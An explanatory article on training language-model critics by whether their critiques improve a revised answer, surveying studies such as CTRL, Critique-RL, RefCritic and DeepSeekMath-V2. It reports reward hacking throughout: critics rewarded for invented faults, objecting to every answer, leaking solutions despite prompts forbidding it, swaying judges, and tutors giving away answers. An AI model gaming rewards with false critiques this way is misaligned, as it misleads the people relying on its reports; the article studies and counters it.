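# Training critiques by whether they move a score rather than whether they are true

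## What a critique is rewarded for, and how a false one can earn the reward

Developers use language models to criticise written work, both to improve a model's answers and to help people check work that they could not easily check alone. To improve an answer, one model writes a first attempt, another model (or the same one) criticises it, and the first model tries again. Researchers now train the critics as well, often by rewarding a critique for what its reader does next. A false critique can earn this reward because it can have the same effect on the reader as a true one.

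*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gave an early sign that flawed critiques can still lead to better answers. It described a way to make a chatbot less harmful without human labels of harm. The researchers prompted a model to give a harmful answer, had it criticise the answer against a written principle and revise it, and later trained a model on the revisions. In samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, the critiques were sometimes reasonable but "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". The revisions were still generally more harmless than the original answers. In one sample, the model had given tips on shoplifting. The first revision removed the tips and suggested a food bank. By the fourth round, the model was objecting that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though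 nothing in the question suggested a child was involved, and the next revision left out any mention of the law.

Bai and colleagues did not reward the critic for its results, so their training cannot explain the wrong critiques. Their samples showed only that a revision can be better than the original response even when the critique was wrong. A training method that rewards the critic for that improvement also rewards the wrong critique.

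### The loop and its rewards

The critic is the model that writes the critique. The actor is the model that wrote the answer and may revise it after reading the critique. The judge is the model or person whose score or verdict supplies the reward; in mathematics and programming an answer key or a set of tests can do that job. A round of training runs from question to answer, from answer to critique, and from critique to revision, after which the judge or the answer key scores both versions. The simplest reward for the critic is then

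indirect reward = score of the revised answer − score of the original answer

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a critique earns 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, −1 when a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 otherwise. Some experiments use only the revised answer's score. *ReCrit* (2026) points out that the result is then 0 whether the actor was wrong throughout or abandoned a right answer under criticism. Subtracting the original answer's score distinguishes the two cases, giving 0 for the first and −1 for the second.

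A direct reward looks at the critique itself. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, whose experiments with mathematics critics come up in the next section, use this one:

direct reward = 1 if the critic's verdict on the original answer is correct, otherwise 0

This reward measures discriminability, or how well the critic tells correct answers from incorrect ones. It checks only the verdict, so a critic that rejects a wrong answer for invented reasons still earns the reward. A stricter direct reward would check each fault the critique names, which requires a judge able to find the faults.

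Reinforcement learning turns either number into a change in the critic. The critic writes many critiques, the training program scores them, and it then adjusts the critic's parameters so that high-scoring texts become more probable and low-scoring ones less. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the comparison takes place within a group. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, have the critic write several critiques of the same answer and have the same actor revise under each of them. The training signal for critique *i*, called its advantage, is

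advantage of *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take four critiques of one wrong answer, two of which lead to a right revision. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training now makes the whole text of the first two critiques more probable, any false sentences included, because the score belongs to the text as a whole. (All four critiques address the same answer, so the original's score is a constant and drops out of the comparison. Subtracting it makes no difference here.)

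Xi and colleagues also penalize the critic for drifting from its starting model. They subtract a small multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained critic's probabilities over text have moved from the original's. The penalty keeps training stable but doesn't make the critiques more accurate. If the starting model already overstates its objections, as Anthropic's did in 2022, keeping the critic close to it preserves that tendency.

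### Four senses of a good critique

Suppose an actor works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 58 = 398. The 58 should be 17 × 4 = 68, so the right answer is 408. A critique that says the 58 is wrong is accurate, while one that says the 340 is wrong is inaccurate, because 17 × 20 is 340. But the inaccurate critique may still be useful if it leads the actor to redo the whole calculation and get 408.

Plausibility depends on the reader. A confident paragraph about place value might persuade a hurried judge that the 340 is wrong. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the model's output. If the critic rejected 398 because its own calculation came to 408, but then cited the 340 as its reason, it misidentified the error and also misreported why it rejected the answer. Some papers call any accurate critique "faithful", but a critic could correctly point to the 58 and still be unfaithful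 if it had rejected the answer for some other reason.

Usefulness is the hardest of these to infer from a score. Kim and colleagues observe that a capable actor may improve its answer without following the critique, while another may fail to improve because it cannot carry out sound advice. They tested this by varying the actor and the critic separately. The same critiques led to larger gains when a larger model revised the answers. With the actor fixed, larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but the revisions gained little on average.

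The indirect reward tracks improvement, whatever caused it, and the direct reward tracks accuracy only as far as a verdict can show it. A reward based on a judge's opinion tracks how plausible the critique seems. A critique earns nothing for being faithful under any of the three.

### A second attempt can help by itself

An actor may improve its answer on a second look, even without a critique. Bai and colleagues tested this by comparing revisions made with and without a critique, using harmlessness scores from another model. Critiques helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones, although the large models' revisions still scored very slightly higher with a critique.

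*Feedback as an Interface* (2026) found a starker result in translation. Models that made a second attempt at their own translations without comments gained 0.39 points on an automatic quality scale of 0 to 100 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.70). Models that revised after reading evaluators' comments fell from 83.46 to 82.13 on average, though translations from German into Chinese gained more than three points. Feedback from real users was not much more helpful in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). Answers that a model rewrote after seeing the user's complaint won 48% of comparisons against answers written from scratch when the evaluator could see the complaint, and 19% when it could not.

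The evidence is mixed. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that an explicit critique stage improved revision in most settings. It helped a weak model most, raising Qwen2.5-1.5B from 55.6% to 58.0% on the MATH500 problem set and from zero to two of the thirty problems in the AIME 2025 competition. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites earlier studies of reasoning in which models failed to improve when they corrected themselves without outside feedback.

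If every critique in a GRPO group prompts the same second attempt, they all share its benefit, which cancels out when GRPO compares their rewards. False critiques are then neither favored nor penalized relative to true ones. This changes when some critiques in the group approve the answer. Approval tends to leave the answer unchanged, while an objection, sound or not, triggers a retry and is credited with the result.

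### The critic that always objects

How much reward a critic earns by objecting depends on how the actor responds. Suppose the actor gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. It corrects half of its wrong answers and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones when told they are wrong.

One critic objects to all 100 answers. The actor repairs 15 of the 30 wrong answers and spoils 3.5 of the 70 right ones, for a net gain of 11.5. A second critic catches 60% of the errors and raises false alarms on 5% of the right answers. It therefore objects to 18 wrong answers, of which the actor repairs 9, and to 3.5 right ones, of which the actor spoils about 0.2, for a net gain of about 8.8. The first critic earns the higher indirect reward, even though 70 of its 100 verdicts are false.

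The order changes when the actor is easier to mislead. By objecting to everything, the first critic wins repairs on the 12 errors that the second one misses, and puts at risk the 66.5 right answers that the second one leaves alone. The second critic wins once

share of right answers spoiled ÷ share of wrong answers repaired > 12 ÷ 66.5 ≈ 0.18

With a repair rate of 50%, the threshold is a spoiling rate of about 9%.

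The constant objector would come out ahead with some real models but not with others. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) asked several models only "Are you sure?" after they had answered correctly. The more compliant models gave up none of their right answers, so the constant objector would come out ahead at any repair rate above zero. GPT-5.2 gave up 20%, so the constant objector would need a repair rate above 100%, which is impossible. The samples were tiny, though, with 20 right answers per model, so GPT-5.2 gave up only four.

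Two independent researchers, Aamir and Bin Adil, tested larger samples in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). They asked two models trivia questions, then challenged the answers with scripted lines of doubt, claimed expertise, distress or social pressure, none of which contained an argument. The models switched to a wrong answer in 42% and 43% of the cases where they had been right, and corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. Their follow-up paper, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), extended the test to eight models and varied the wording of the challenges. Applying some of the follow-up's rates to the 100-answer example gives the following.

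| Actor | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Net gain if the critic always objects | Net gain with the discriminating critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 50% | +11.5 | +8.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 31.0% | 7.9% | −19.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 18.3% | 19.4% | −7.0 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 15.1% | 22.9% | −3.7 | +3.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 31.9% | 33.3% | −12.3 | +4.9 |

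Objecting to every answer lowers accuracy with all eight models. Aamir and Bin Adil call such challenges roughly neutral for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, because by that size the challenges correct wrong answers at about the same rate as they overturn right ones. But equal rates still lower accuracy when right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one.

These are fairly small models answering trivia, where there is presumably little to recompute, but an actor can redo arithmetic. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had models trace a small program through many rounds and answer a question about the result, then challenged the answer without giving reasons. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies with visible calculation rose from 15% without a challenge to between 70% and 91% under most of the civil challenges, and about 85% to 94% of those replies ended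 on the right answer. Under a mildly worded doubt, it gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, told with fair confidence that the opposite was true, gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any work.

A critic that invents its objections could therefore do well with Sonnet as its actor and badly with Haiku. The indirect reward discourages false alarms only to the extent that the actor falls for them, so it discourages them less when the actor resists false criticism. Even the discriminating critic in the example need not describe faults accurately, because it has to object to wrong answers but its reward doesn't depend on naming the actual fault.

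### Giving away the answer

A critic that can solve the problem can take a shortcut to a good revision by writing the solution into the critique. "Your 340 is wrong; the total is 408" contains a false diagnosis and a correct answer, and the critic gets full reward if the actor copies the answer. *RealCritic* (2025), a benchmark that rates critiques by the corrections they lead to, needed an extra check for this. It disqualifies a model that solves the problem before criticising, or that identifies an error and then bypasses it with its own solution.

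Experiments with tutoring models show how strongly training can push in this direction. A tutor, much like a critic, earns its reward through what someone else does after reading its output. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor with GRPO against a simulated student. When the reward was only the student's success on the problem after the conversation, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of dialogues, against 29.3% before training. The improvement in the student's success rate rose from 11.3 to 36.2 percentage points. At one setting, a penalty for giving away the solution or teaching unhelpfully reduced the leaks to 10.6% and the improvement to 25.3 points.

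Two of the same researchers and a new colleague later tried to make leaking pointless. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tested the student on a new variant of the problem and hid the tutor's side of the conversation during the test. The tutor still gave the answer away in 61% of dialogues. With two further checks, that everything the tutor stated was correct and that it had not given the solution away, it did so in 31%. The student's gain was almost the same (0.23 without the checks, 0.25 with them), but a separate judge rated the tutor's factual correctness at 3.43 out of 5 without the checks and 4.19 with them. Macina and colleagues conclude that training does not remove a behaviour that carries no penalty. This applies to false statements as much as to leaks, though their comparison dropped both checks together and used one model size and a single training run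 for each version.

### Swaying the judge

In all of these cases, the final answer can actually improve. The indirect reward then reflects a real improvement but goes to the wrong text. In reward hacking in the usual sense, by contrast, the score rises and the answer does not improve. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward-based training, describes reward hacking as exploiting unintended shortcuts in the reward to score highly without doing the task. It connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

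A false critique has much more room to earn the reward when a judge reads the answer and forms an opinion than when the answer is scored against a key. In a later stage of their work, Bai and colleagues trained a chatbot directly against a model's preferences and found that too much of this training made it overly harsh. It also added stock phrases to its replies to provocative questions, telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for". If an actor revises its answers for this kind of judge, its critic can earn reward by steering it towards such phrases. In debate, models argue before a judge and the verdict is the reward, so a critic can earn it without an actor's help.

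Models that give verdicts can be influenced this way, some much more than others. Huang and Zhang gave eleven commercial models short moral stories, let them reach a verdict, and then had a user state the opposite opinion fairly confidently but without an argument. This raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its verdict by 38 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose by 17.5 points even on stories where it had given the same verdict 21 times out of 21, while Claude Opus 5's did not change. Huang and Zhang also tested whether placing a written justification beside a model's verdict would make the verdict hold better under pressure, and found that it helped slightly. Filler of the same length that claimed careful thought but offered no argument gave much of the same protection. A real argument added to that protection only for Claude Haiku 4.5.

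## Code and mathematics critics rewarded when the revised answer is correct

When tests or an answer key supply the score, a critic cannot raise it by persuading a judge. To earn an indirect reward, its critique must lead to a revised answer that is correct, or at least passes every test the researchers have. But the tests check only the revised program and the key checks only the final number, so the critique's own claims go unchecked.

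Researchers were already training critics this way in 2023. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek et al., 2023) rewarded a small critic for how closely GPT-3's revised answers matched reference answers. It did not rate the critiques themselves, because different critiques can lead to the same correct answer. *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke et al., 2023) trained a model to advise an agent after a failed attempt, using the change in score from one attempt to the next as the reward.

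### A critic for a fixed code generator

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to competitive programming and calls it CTRL. The actor and critic both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and training changes only the critic. The critic reads a problem and the actor's program, then writes an analysis, suggested improvements and a one-word verdict. Its prompt forbids it from giving a solution directly. The actor then rewrites the program in response to the critique.

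Without training, the critic barely helped. On CodeContests, a collection of hard competition problems, the actor's first programs passed all the tests 7.88% of the time, and its revisions after reading the critiques passed 8.36% of the time. When the same critic was given the results of running the program, the pass rate after revision rose to 11.76%.

The first training stage uses that difference. Xie and colleagues run each program on its tests and turn the outcome into a hint for the critic. If the program passes, the hint is to praise it briefly. If it fails completely, the hint is to suggest starting over. If it fails partially, the hint contains the input, the expected output and the actual output. The critic writes a critique using the hint, and the researchers then train it to produce the same critique without the hint. They call this supervised fine-tuning, which means training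 a model to imitate example texts.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 18,820 problems. The critic writes eight critiques of the same program, the actor revises the program under each one, and a critique earns 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues had first tried an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional network to predict the reward a text will receive, but they found the predictions unstable. They explain that a critique's quality depends on many aspects, so the network could not learn which parts had earned the reward. GRPO avoids this problem because it scores each critique as a whole.

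The table below shows the results on CodeContests after one revision. The two middle columns count programs as a percentage of all problems, and the last gives the share of initially correct programs that the revision broke.

| Critic | Revised programs that pass | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs broken | Share of right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – | – |
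| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% | 26% |
| CTRL, first stage only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 38% |
| CTRL, both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11% |

After imitation training, the critic prompted more repairs but also caused more working programs to break, and the two effects cancelled out. Reinforcement learning then cut the breakages by almost three quarters. Five rounds of criticism and revision raised the pass rate to 16.24%, about double the starting rate.

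Other tests were less favorable. With GPT-4o as the actor, the trained critic raised the CodeContests pass rate from 20.61% to 23.03%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, it raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 32.32% to 33.39%, while the untrained critic raised it to 35.36%. On the easier MBPP+ problems, where the original actor already passed 77.83%, the trained critic prompted fewer repairs than the untrained one (2.43% of all problems against 3.49%). Its final pass rate was still one point higher because its critiques led the actor to break far fewer correct programs (1.43% against 3.49%).

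The critic's verdicts provide little evidence that it broke fewer programs because it had learned to recognise the good ones. Xie and colleagues scored the verdicts with F1, which combines how many cases of a class the critic finds with how often it is right when it names that class. Averaged over passing and failing programs, F1 rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the imitation stage, when the critic learned from hints based on real test results. Reinforcement learning added only half a point, with the score for one class rising and the other falling. The critic's comments on good programs probably became less damaging, even where its verdicts were no better.

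The actor also made bigger changes after the trained critic's comments. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, its revisions scored an average of 0.31 against the original program, compared with 0.48 after the untrained critic's comments. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that the trained critic is willing to recommend structural changes where they are needed. But a thorough rewrite is also closer to a fresh attempt, so it is harder to credit the result to any particular fault the critic named. The revised programs were also slower, with 16.6% running out of time on LiveCodeBench, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

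Xie and colleagues print a critique that shows how a false criticism can survive this kind of training. The problem asks how many substrings of a string of 0s and 1s contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The actor's program adds the number with at most *k* zeros to the number with at most *k* ones, so it counts a substring twice if it meets both conditions. For the string "10" and *k* = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3. The critic mentioned this overlap, but it also wrongly claimed that the program fails to consider every substring, when each of the two counts considers them all. It advised using nested loops to check every substring against the condition. That method is slow but correct, and the advice would have worked just as well if the critic had made only the false criticism.

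In another printed example, the diagnosis is vague (the program does not handle a circular arrangement correctly), while the suggestions amount to a five-step algorithm that solves the problem. The prompt bans direct solutions but evidently allows this, and the reward encourages it.

### Too cautious or too eager

Xi and colleagues looked more closely at how the critic's verdicts change under indirect rewards. Xi and colleagues released their method, Critique-RL, in October 2025 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their pilot experiment used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B as both actor and critic. They first trained the actor to revise its answers in line with critiques, and trained the critic to imitate critiques that had led to correct revisions. Then they fixed the actor and tried three indirect rewards for the critic,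 scoring a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0:

refinement reward = score of the revised answer

difference reward = score of the revised answer − score of the original answer

correction reward = 1 if a wrong answer becomes right; 0.2 if a right answer stays right; 0 if the revised answer is wrong

The refinement and difference rewards made the critic too conservative. The actor changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it hardly got better at correcting wrong answers because the critiques tended to favor keeping the original answer. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive. The actor corrected more wrong answers, but the critiques still led it to abandon right ones. Accuracy after revision was disappointing in both cases.

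A small calculation shows how the same critic and actor could go wrong in opposite directions. Suppose the critic gives an answer probability *p* of being right. If it approves, the actor keeps the answer. If it objects, the actor repairs a wrong answer with probability *f* and spoils a right one with probability *s*. Then, compared with approving, objecting gains the critic on average

(1 − *p*)*f* − *ps* under the refinement or difference reward

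(1 − *p*)*f* − 0.2*ps* under the correction reward

The original answer's score again cancels out of the comparison, so the refinement and difference rewards give the same result. This fits the similar behaviour Xi and colleagues observed. The correction reward differs because the critic loses only 0.2 when a revision spoils a correct answer.

Suppose the actor is three times as likely to spoil a right answer as to repair a wrong one. This is plausible for a small model trained to follow its critic's suggestions, since it can follow a false objection without doing the mathematics needed to repair a wrong answer. Under the refinement reward, objecting is then worthwhile only if the answer has less than a 25% chance of being right, so a critic that follows this incentive approves an answer it considers 70% likely to be wrong. Under the correction reward the threshold is 62.5%, so the critic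 objects to an answer it considers 60% likely to be right.

Moving this threshold changes how often the critic approves answers, but not how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones (its discriminability). A critic that approves more often will correctly approve more right answers but miss more errors, and one that objects more often will do the reverse. Xi and colleagues measured verdict accuracy separately for originally right and originally wrong answers, and found that each of the three rewards improved the critic's judgement of one class and worsened it for the other. They suggest this happens because all three rewards depend on the actor's answers and so don't account for discriminability.

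The critic also learns little from these rewards about errors that the actor cannot fix. Suppose one critique misses an error, and another finds it but the actor still gets the answer wrong. Both critiques earn the same reward under all three schemes, even though only the second gives a correct verdict.

### Training the verdict first

Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In Stage I, the critic earns only the direct reward for a correct verdict, whatever the actor does next. Stage II brings in the actor's revision but keeps paying for the verdict:

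Stage II reward = score of the revised answer + β × direct reward

A KL penalty also holds the critic close to its Stage I version. Now a critic that spots an error earns something even if the actor fails to fix it, and a false alarm loses something even if the actor ignores it. This pulls the threshold for objecting back towards 50%. If the actor repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 60% of right ones, a β of 0.9 moves it from 25% to about 42%. (Xi and colleagues give β as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another. They report that results are not sensitive to it, but they tried only values from 0.88 to 0.92.)

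Their main experiments used three training sets: MATH (competition problems), GSM8K and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). They compared Critique-RL with a critic trained only by imitation and with critics trained on indirect rewards in the manner of Retroformer and CTRL. With Qwen2.5-7B, the results on the test questions were:

| Critic | MATH: revised answers right | MATH: verdicts correct | GSM8K: revised answers right | GSM8K: verdicts correct | AQuA: revised answers right | AQuA: verdicts correct |
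|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – | 63.4% | – |
| Imitation only | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Retroformer | 52.3% | 68.0% | 80.8% | 77.1% | 63.4% | 70.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 71.7% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% | 65.8% | 78.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 9.02% is the average improvement in percentage points on these three tests, compared with using no critic. The average improvement was 5.70 points on SVAMP and TheoremQA, which the critic had not trained on. The advantage over CTRL is smaller, at about 3.9 points on the first three tests and 2.5 on the other two.

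Xi and colleagues also tested the 3-billion-parameter model with parts of the method removed. On MATH, the full method reached 48.6% accuracy after revision, and 82.8% of its verdicts were correct. Stage I alone raised verdict accuracy from the imitation-trained critic's 66.5% to 78.7%, but raised accuracy after revision only from 44.2% to 45.9%. A critic may identify a wrong answer and still offer no useful advice for fixing it. Without the verdict reward and its KL penalty, Stage II reached 47.3% on MATH, but verdict accuracy on AQuA fell to 61.6%, below the 68.2% from Stage I alone. The choice of indirect reward mattered much less when the verdict reward was included. Even the correction reward, which had produced the aggressive critic in the pilot, reached 47.7% on MATH with 82.0% of verdicts correct.

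Rewarding critics for correct verdicts therefore largely prevents both failures. It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from better criticism, because Xi and colleagues did not compare their critics with a plain second attempt. One of their tests suggests that the second attempt can matter a great deal. They paired their critics with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on university-level questions from TheoremQA. The actor got 21.6% right at first. The CTRL critic's verdicts were correct 21.3% of the time, about what it would have scored by approving everything, yet the actor's accuracy rose to 29.0%. Critique-RL's verdicts were correct 51.1% of the time, about 30 points more often, but the actor's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 30.4%. The pattern was different for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger actor without the same training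 in long reasoning, which gained 0.1 points from the CTRL critic and 2.1 from Critique-RL.

Another way to deal with bad objections is to train the actor to resist them. *ReCrit* gives the actor a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer. The actor therefore gets 1.6 less for abandoning a right answer than for keeping it, compared with only 0.2 less under the correction reward in the Critique-RL pilot. On three sets of science questions, the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5%, while rewarding only the final answer added little. Criticism becomes less likely to mislead the actor, but the critic also loses less reward for false alarms because the actor resists them.

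In their one direct check of what the critiques contained, Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reference solutions and asked it to assess 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. It rated 96.2% of the verdicts correct and 93.3% of the critiques high-quality. Since every original answer in this sample was wrong, the other 3.8%, about 23 critiques, misjudged a wrong answer that the actor then fixed anyway. These ratings are good evidence that this critic's successes mostly rest on sound criticism. But the sample excludes critiques that failed and those that spoiled right answers, where invented faults are more likely. It also covers only the critic trained with the verdict reward, so it cannot show what the indirect reward does by itself.

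### Rewarding the verdict and the revision together

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained a critic by imitation, keeping only examples with correct verdicts, and tested it on AIME 2025, a demanding school mathematics competition. With Qwen2.5-14B as the actor, verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but revision raised the share of correct answers only from 14.4% to 15.0%. (A critic that rejected everything would score about 86% on verdicts if the test answers contained the usual share of wrong ones.) Tang and colleagues read the critiques and found that the critic often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning. Its feedback usually pointed to a location but gave vague advice or restated the problem. They do not say how often either happened.

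Their remedy combines the two kinds of reward in a single formula:

reward = direct reward for the verdict + λ × (share of revised answers that are right)

The λ term counts only when the original answer was wrong and the critic rejected it, so rejecting a correct answer earns nothing. The actor also writes eight revisions for each critique instead of one, so a single lucky revision adds only one eighth of λ, whereas in CTRL it earns the critique the full reward.

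Revisions are expensive to generate, so Tang and colleagues trained for 600 steps with λ = 0, which rewards the verdict alone, and then for 300 steps with λ = 1. The Qwen actor's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by 6.8 points to 21.2%. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as the base for both actor and critic, the rise was 7.2 points, to 56.3%. To isolate the effect of the refinement reward, they also gave the Qwen critic the extra 300 steps with λ still at 0:

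| Training of the Qwen critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| 600 steps on verdicts | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| 300 more steps on verdicts | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| 300 more steps on verdicts and revisions | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Rewarding verdicts produced most of the improvement, and the refinement reward added between 1.3 and 2.1 points. One reason is that the actor revised only answers that the critic had rejected, so better verdicts left more right answers unchanged and sent more wrong ones back for revision, whatever else the critique contained. For the DeepSeek critic, the last stage raised the AIME 2025 score but slightly lowered the other two.

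Tang and colleagues then used ProcessBench, a benchmark of worked solutions to mathematics problems, to test whether their critic could identify the step where a solution goes wrong or recognise that the whole solution is right. Because the critics write ordinary prose, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was given each critique and the solution, but not the problem, and extracted the number of the step that the critic had rejected. The score is an F1 that combines performance on wrong and right solutions.

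The Qwen critic averaged 68.0 over four sets of problems, against 49.7 for the model it started from. The DeepSeek critic rose from 68.8 to 77.1. Both beat a specialised 7-billion-parameter model that scores solutions step by step (56.5), although RefCritic's training used no labels for individual steps. This is the strongest evidence among these three projects that a critic rewarded for verdicts and revisions can also become better at locating errors.

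Tang and colleagues compared the finished critics with their starting models but did not repeat the test without the refinement reward, so it is unclear which part of the training was responsible for the improvement. The critiques also grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for Qwen and from 3,000 to 8,000 for DeepSeek. The extra length gives a critic room to work through a solution line by line, which alone may have made its critiques more accurate.

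*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) offers a partial answer from a related set-up, in which a single model solves a problem and criticises its own steps as it goes. After reinforcement learning without a reward for its critiques, the model detected 31.6% of its wrong steps, as judged by GPT-5-mini, compared with 57.3% when critiques were rewarded. For whole answers, the figures were 21.2% and 42.6%. Rewarding critiques therefore seems to help a model find its errors much more than training it only to solve problems.

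### Whether the named fault exists

A critic can find the right step and still name the wrong fault. If the sum 340 + 58 from the earlier example were a single step, a critic that blamed the 340 instead of the 58 would still get full marks on ProcessBench. An answer key can't check which fault the critic named either. *RealCritic* notes that the problems have known answers but the critiques have no ground truth of their own. *Judging the Justification* (2026) makes the same complaint about models that explain which of two responses is better, arguing that training them on the verdict alone fails to separate a well-supported judgement from one that reached the same verdict through bad reasoning.

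*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an idea of the gap between correctly judging a solution wrong and correctly naming its errors. The researchers took 85 wrong solutions by a small model, cut them off at various points, and asked a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to list the errors without seeing the reference answer. Another model, which had the answer, checked every listed error. Depending on how the researchers grouped the excerpts, between 73% and 81% of the errors were real, counting mistakes that followed from earlier ones. All 85 solutions ended in a wrong answer, so a critic that called every full solution wrong would have been right every time, even though about a quarter of the listed errors did not exist.

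That critic was not trained with a reward for revisions, so the figure is a baseline and not an effect of such training. Xie and colleagues report no such count for CTRL, and Xi and colleagues checked only their successful critiques. Whether an indirect reward makes invented faults more or less common in code and mathematics is therefore still unknown.

The same project also shows why a right final answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. In the full method, the small model rewrites its solution after seeing both the critique and the reference answer, then learns from the rewrite. Removing the answer lowered its later test accuracy by 0.85 points, while removing only the critique lowered it by 5.90, to below the level of ordinary training without rewriting. The researchers think that the model, given only the answer, reached it without correcting the derivation. Such a rewrite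 would still be graded correct, so a critic that leaked the answer would be rewarded even though the solution was still wrong in its reasoning.

To reward accurate critiques, researchers have to score what the critiques claim. Kim and colleagues train writing critics with a reward called TAIScore, which gives credit only if the critic names a real weakness, the actor acts on it and that aspect improves. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes meta-verification, which penalises invented defects in mathematical reasoning. Both methods need a model to do the checking.

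Running code can check some of a critic's claims without relying on a model's judgment. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a program will pass its tests and, if not, which of seven types of failure will occur, such as a syntax error, a timeout or a wrong result. The coder is trained at the same time, and the critic's scores influence it only to the extent that they agree with the test results for the same group of programs. With Qwen3-8B, the average pass rate on six sets of programming problems was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for a coder trained on test results alone. Cao and He attribute part of the gain to the training on failure types.

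A critic trained this way is penalized for blaming a timeout on a syntax error, but the categories are coarse. In the substring problem, the program runs normally and returns 6 instead of 3, which counts as a wrong result. That label fits both the real fault, double counting, and the imaginary one, missing substrings.

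## Proof checkers rewarded for the right score, whatever the reasons

A mathematical proof has no test suite and often no final number to compare with an answer key, so someone has to read the steps. In November 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model that does this itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes its training. The critic, called a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0.

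To train the verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning from this reward:

score-only reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the response contains both an evaluation and a score, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 earns 0.5.

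Shao and colleagues point out that a verifier earns the full reward for a flawed proof if it predicts the right score, even if it invents the faults. The verdict reward in Critique-RL has the same problem, but it matters more here because a proof writer needs the list of faults to repair the proof.

### Checking whether the named faults exist

Shao and colleagues' remedy is a second check, which they call meta-verification. They first trained a verifier with the score-only reward. Mathematicians then rated the quality of its analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings.

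The meta-verifier sees the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis. Its instructions tell it not to solve the problem or grade the proof. It has to decide whether each named fault exists, whether the analysis explains the fault correctly, and whether the faults justify the score. If every named fault is wrong, the analysis gets 0, and if only some are wrong it gets 0.5. An analysis whose faults are all real gets 1, unless it misstates something or gives a score that does not fit the faults, in which case it gets 0.5. The verifier's new reward multiplies the old one by this rating:

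reward with meta-verification = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's rating

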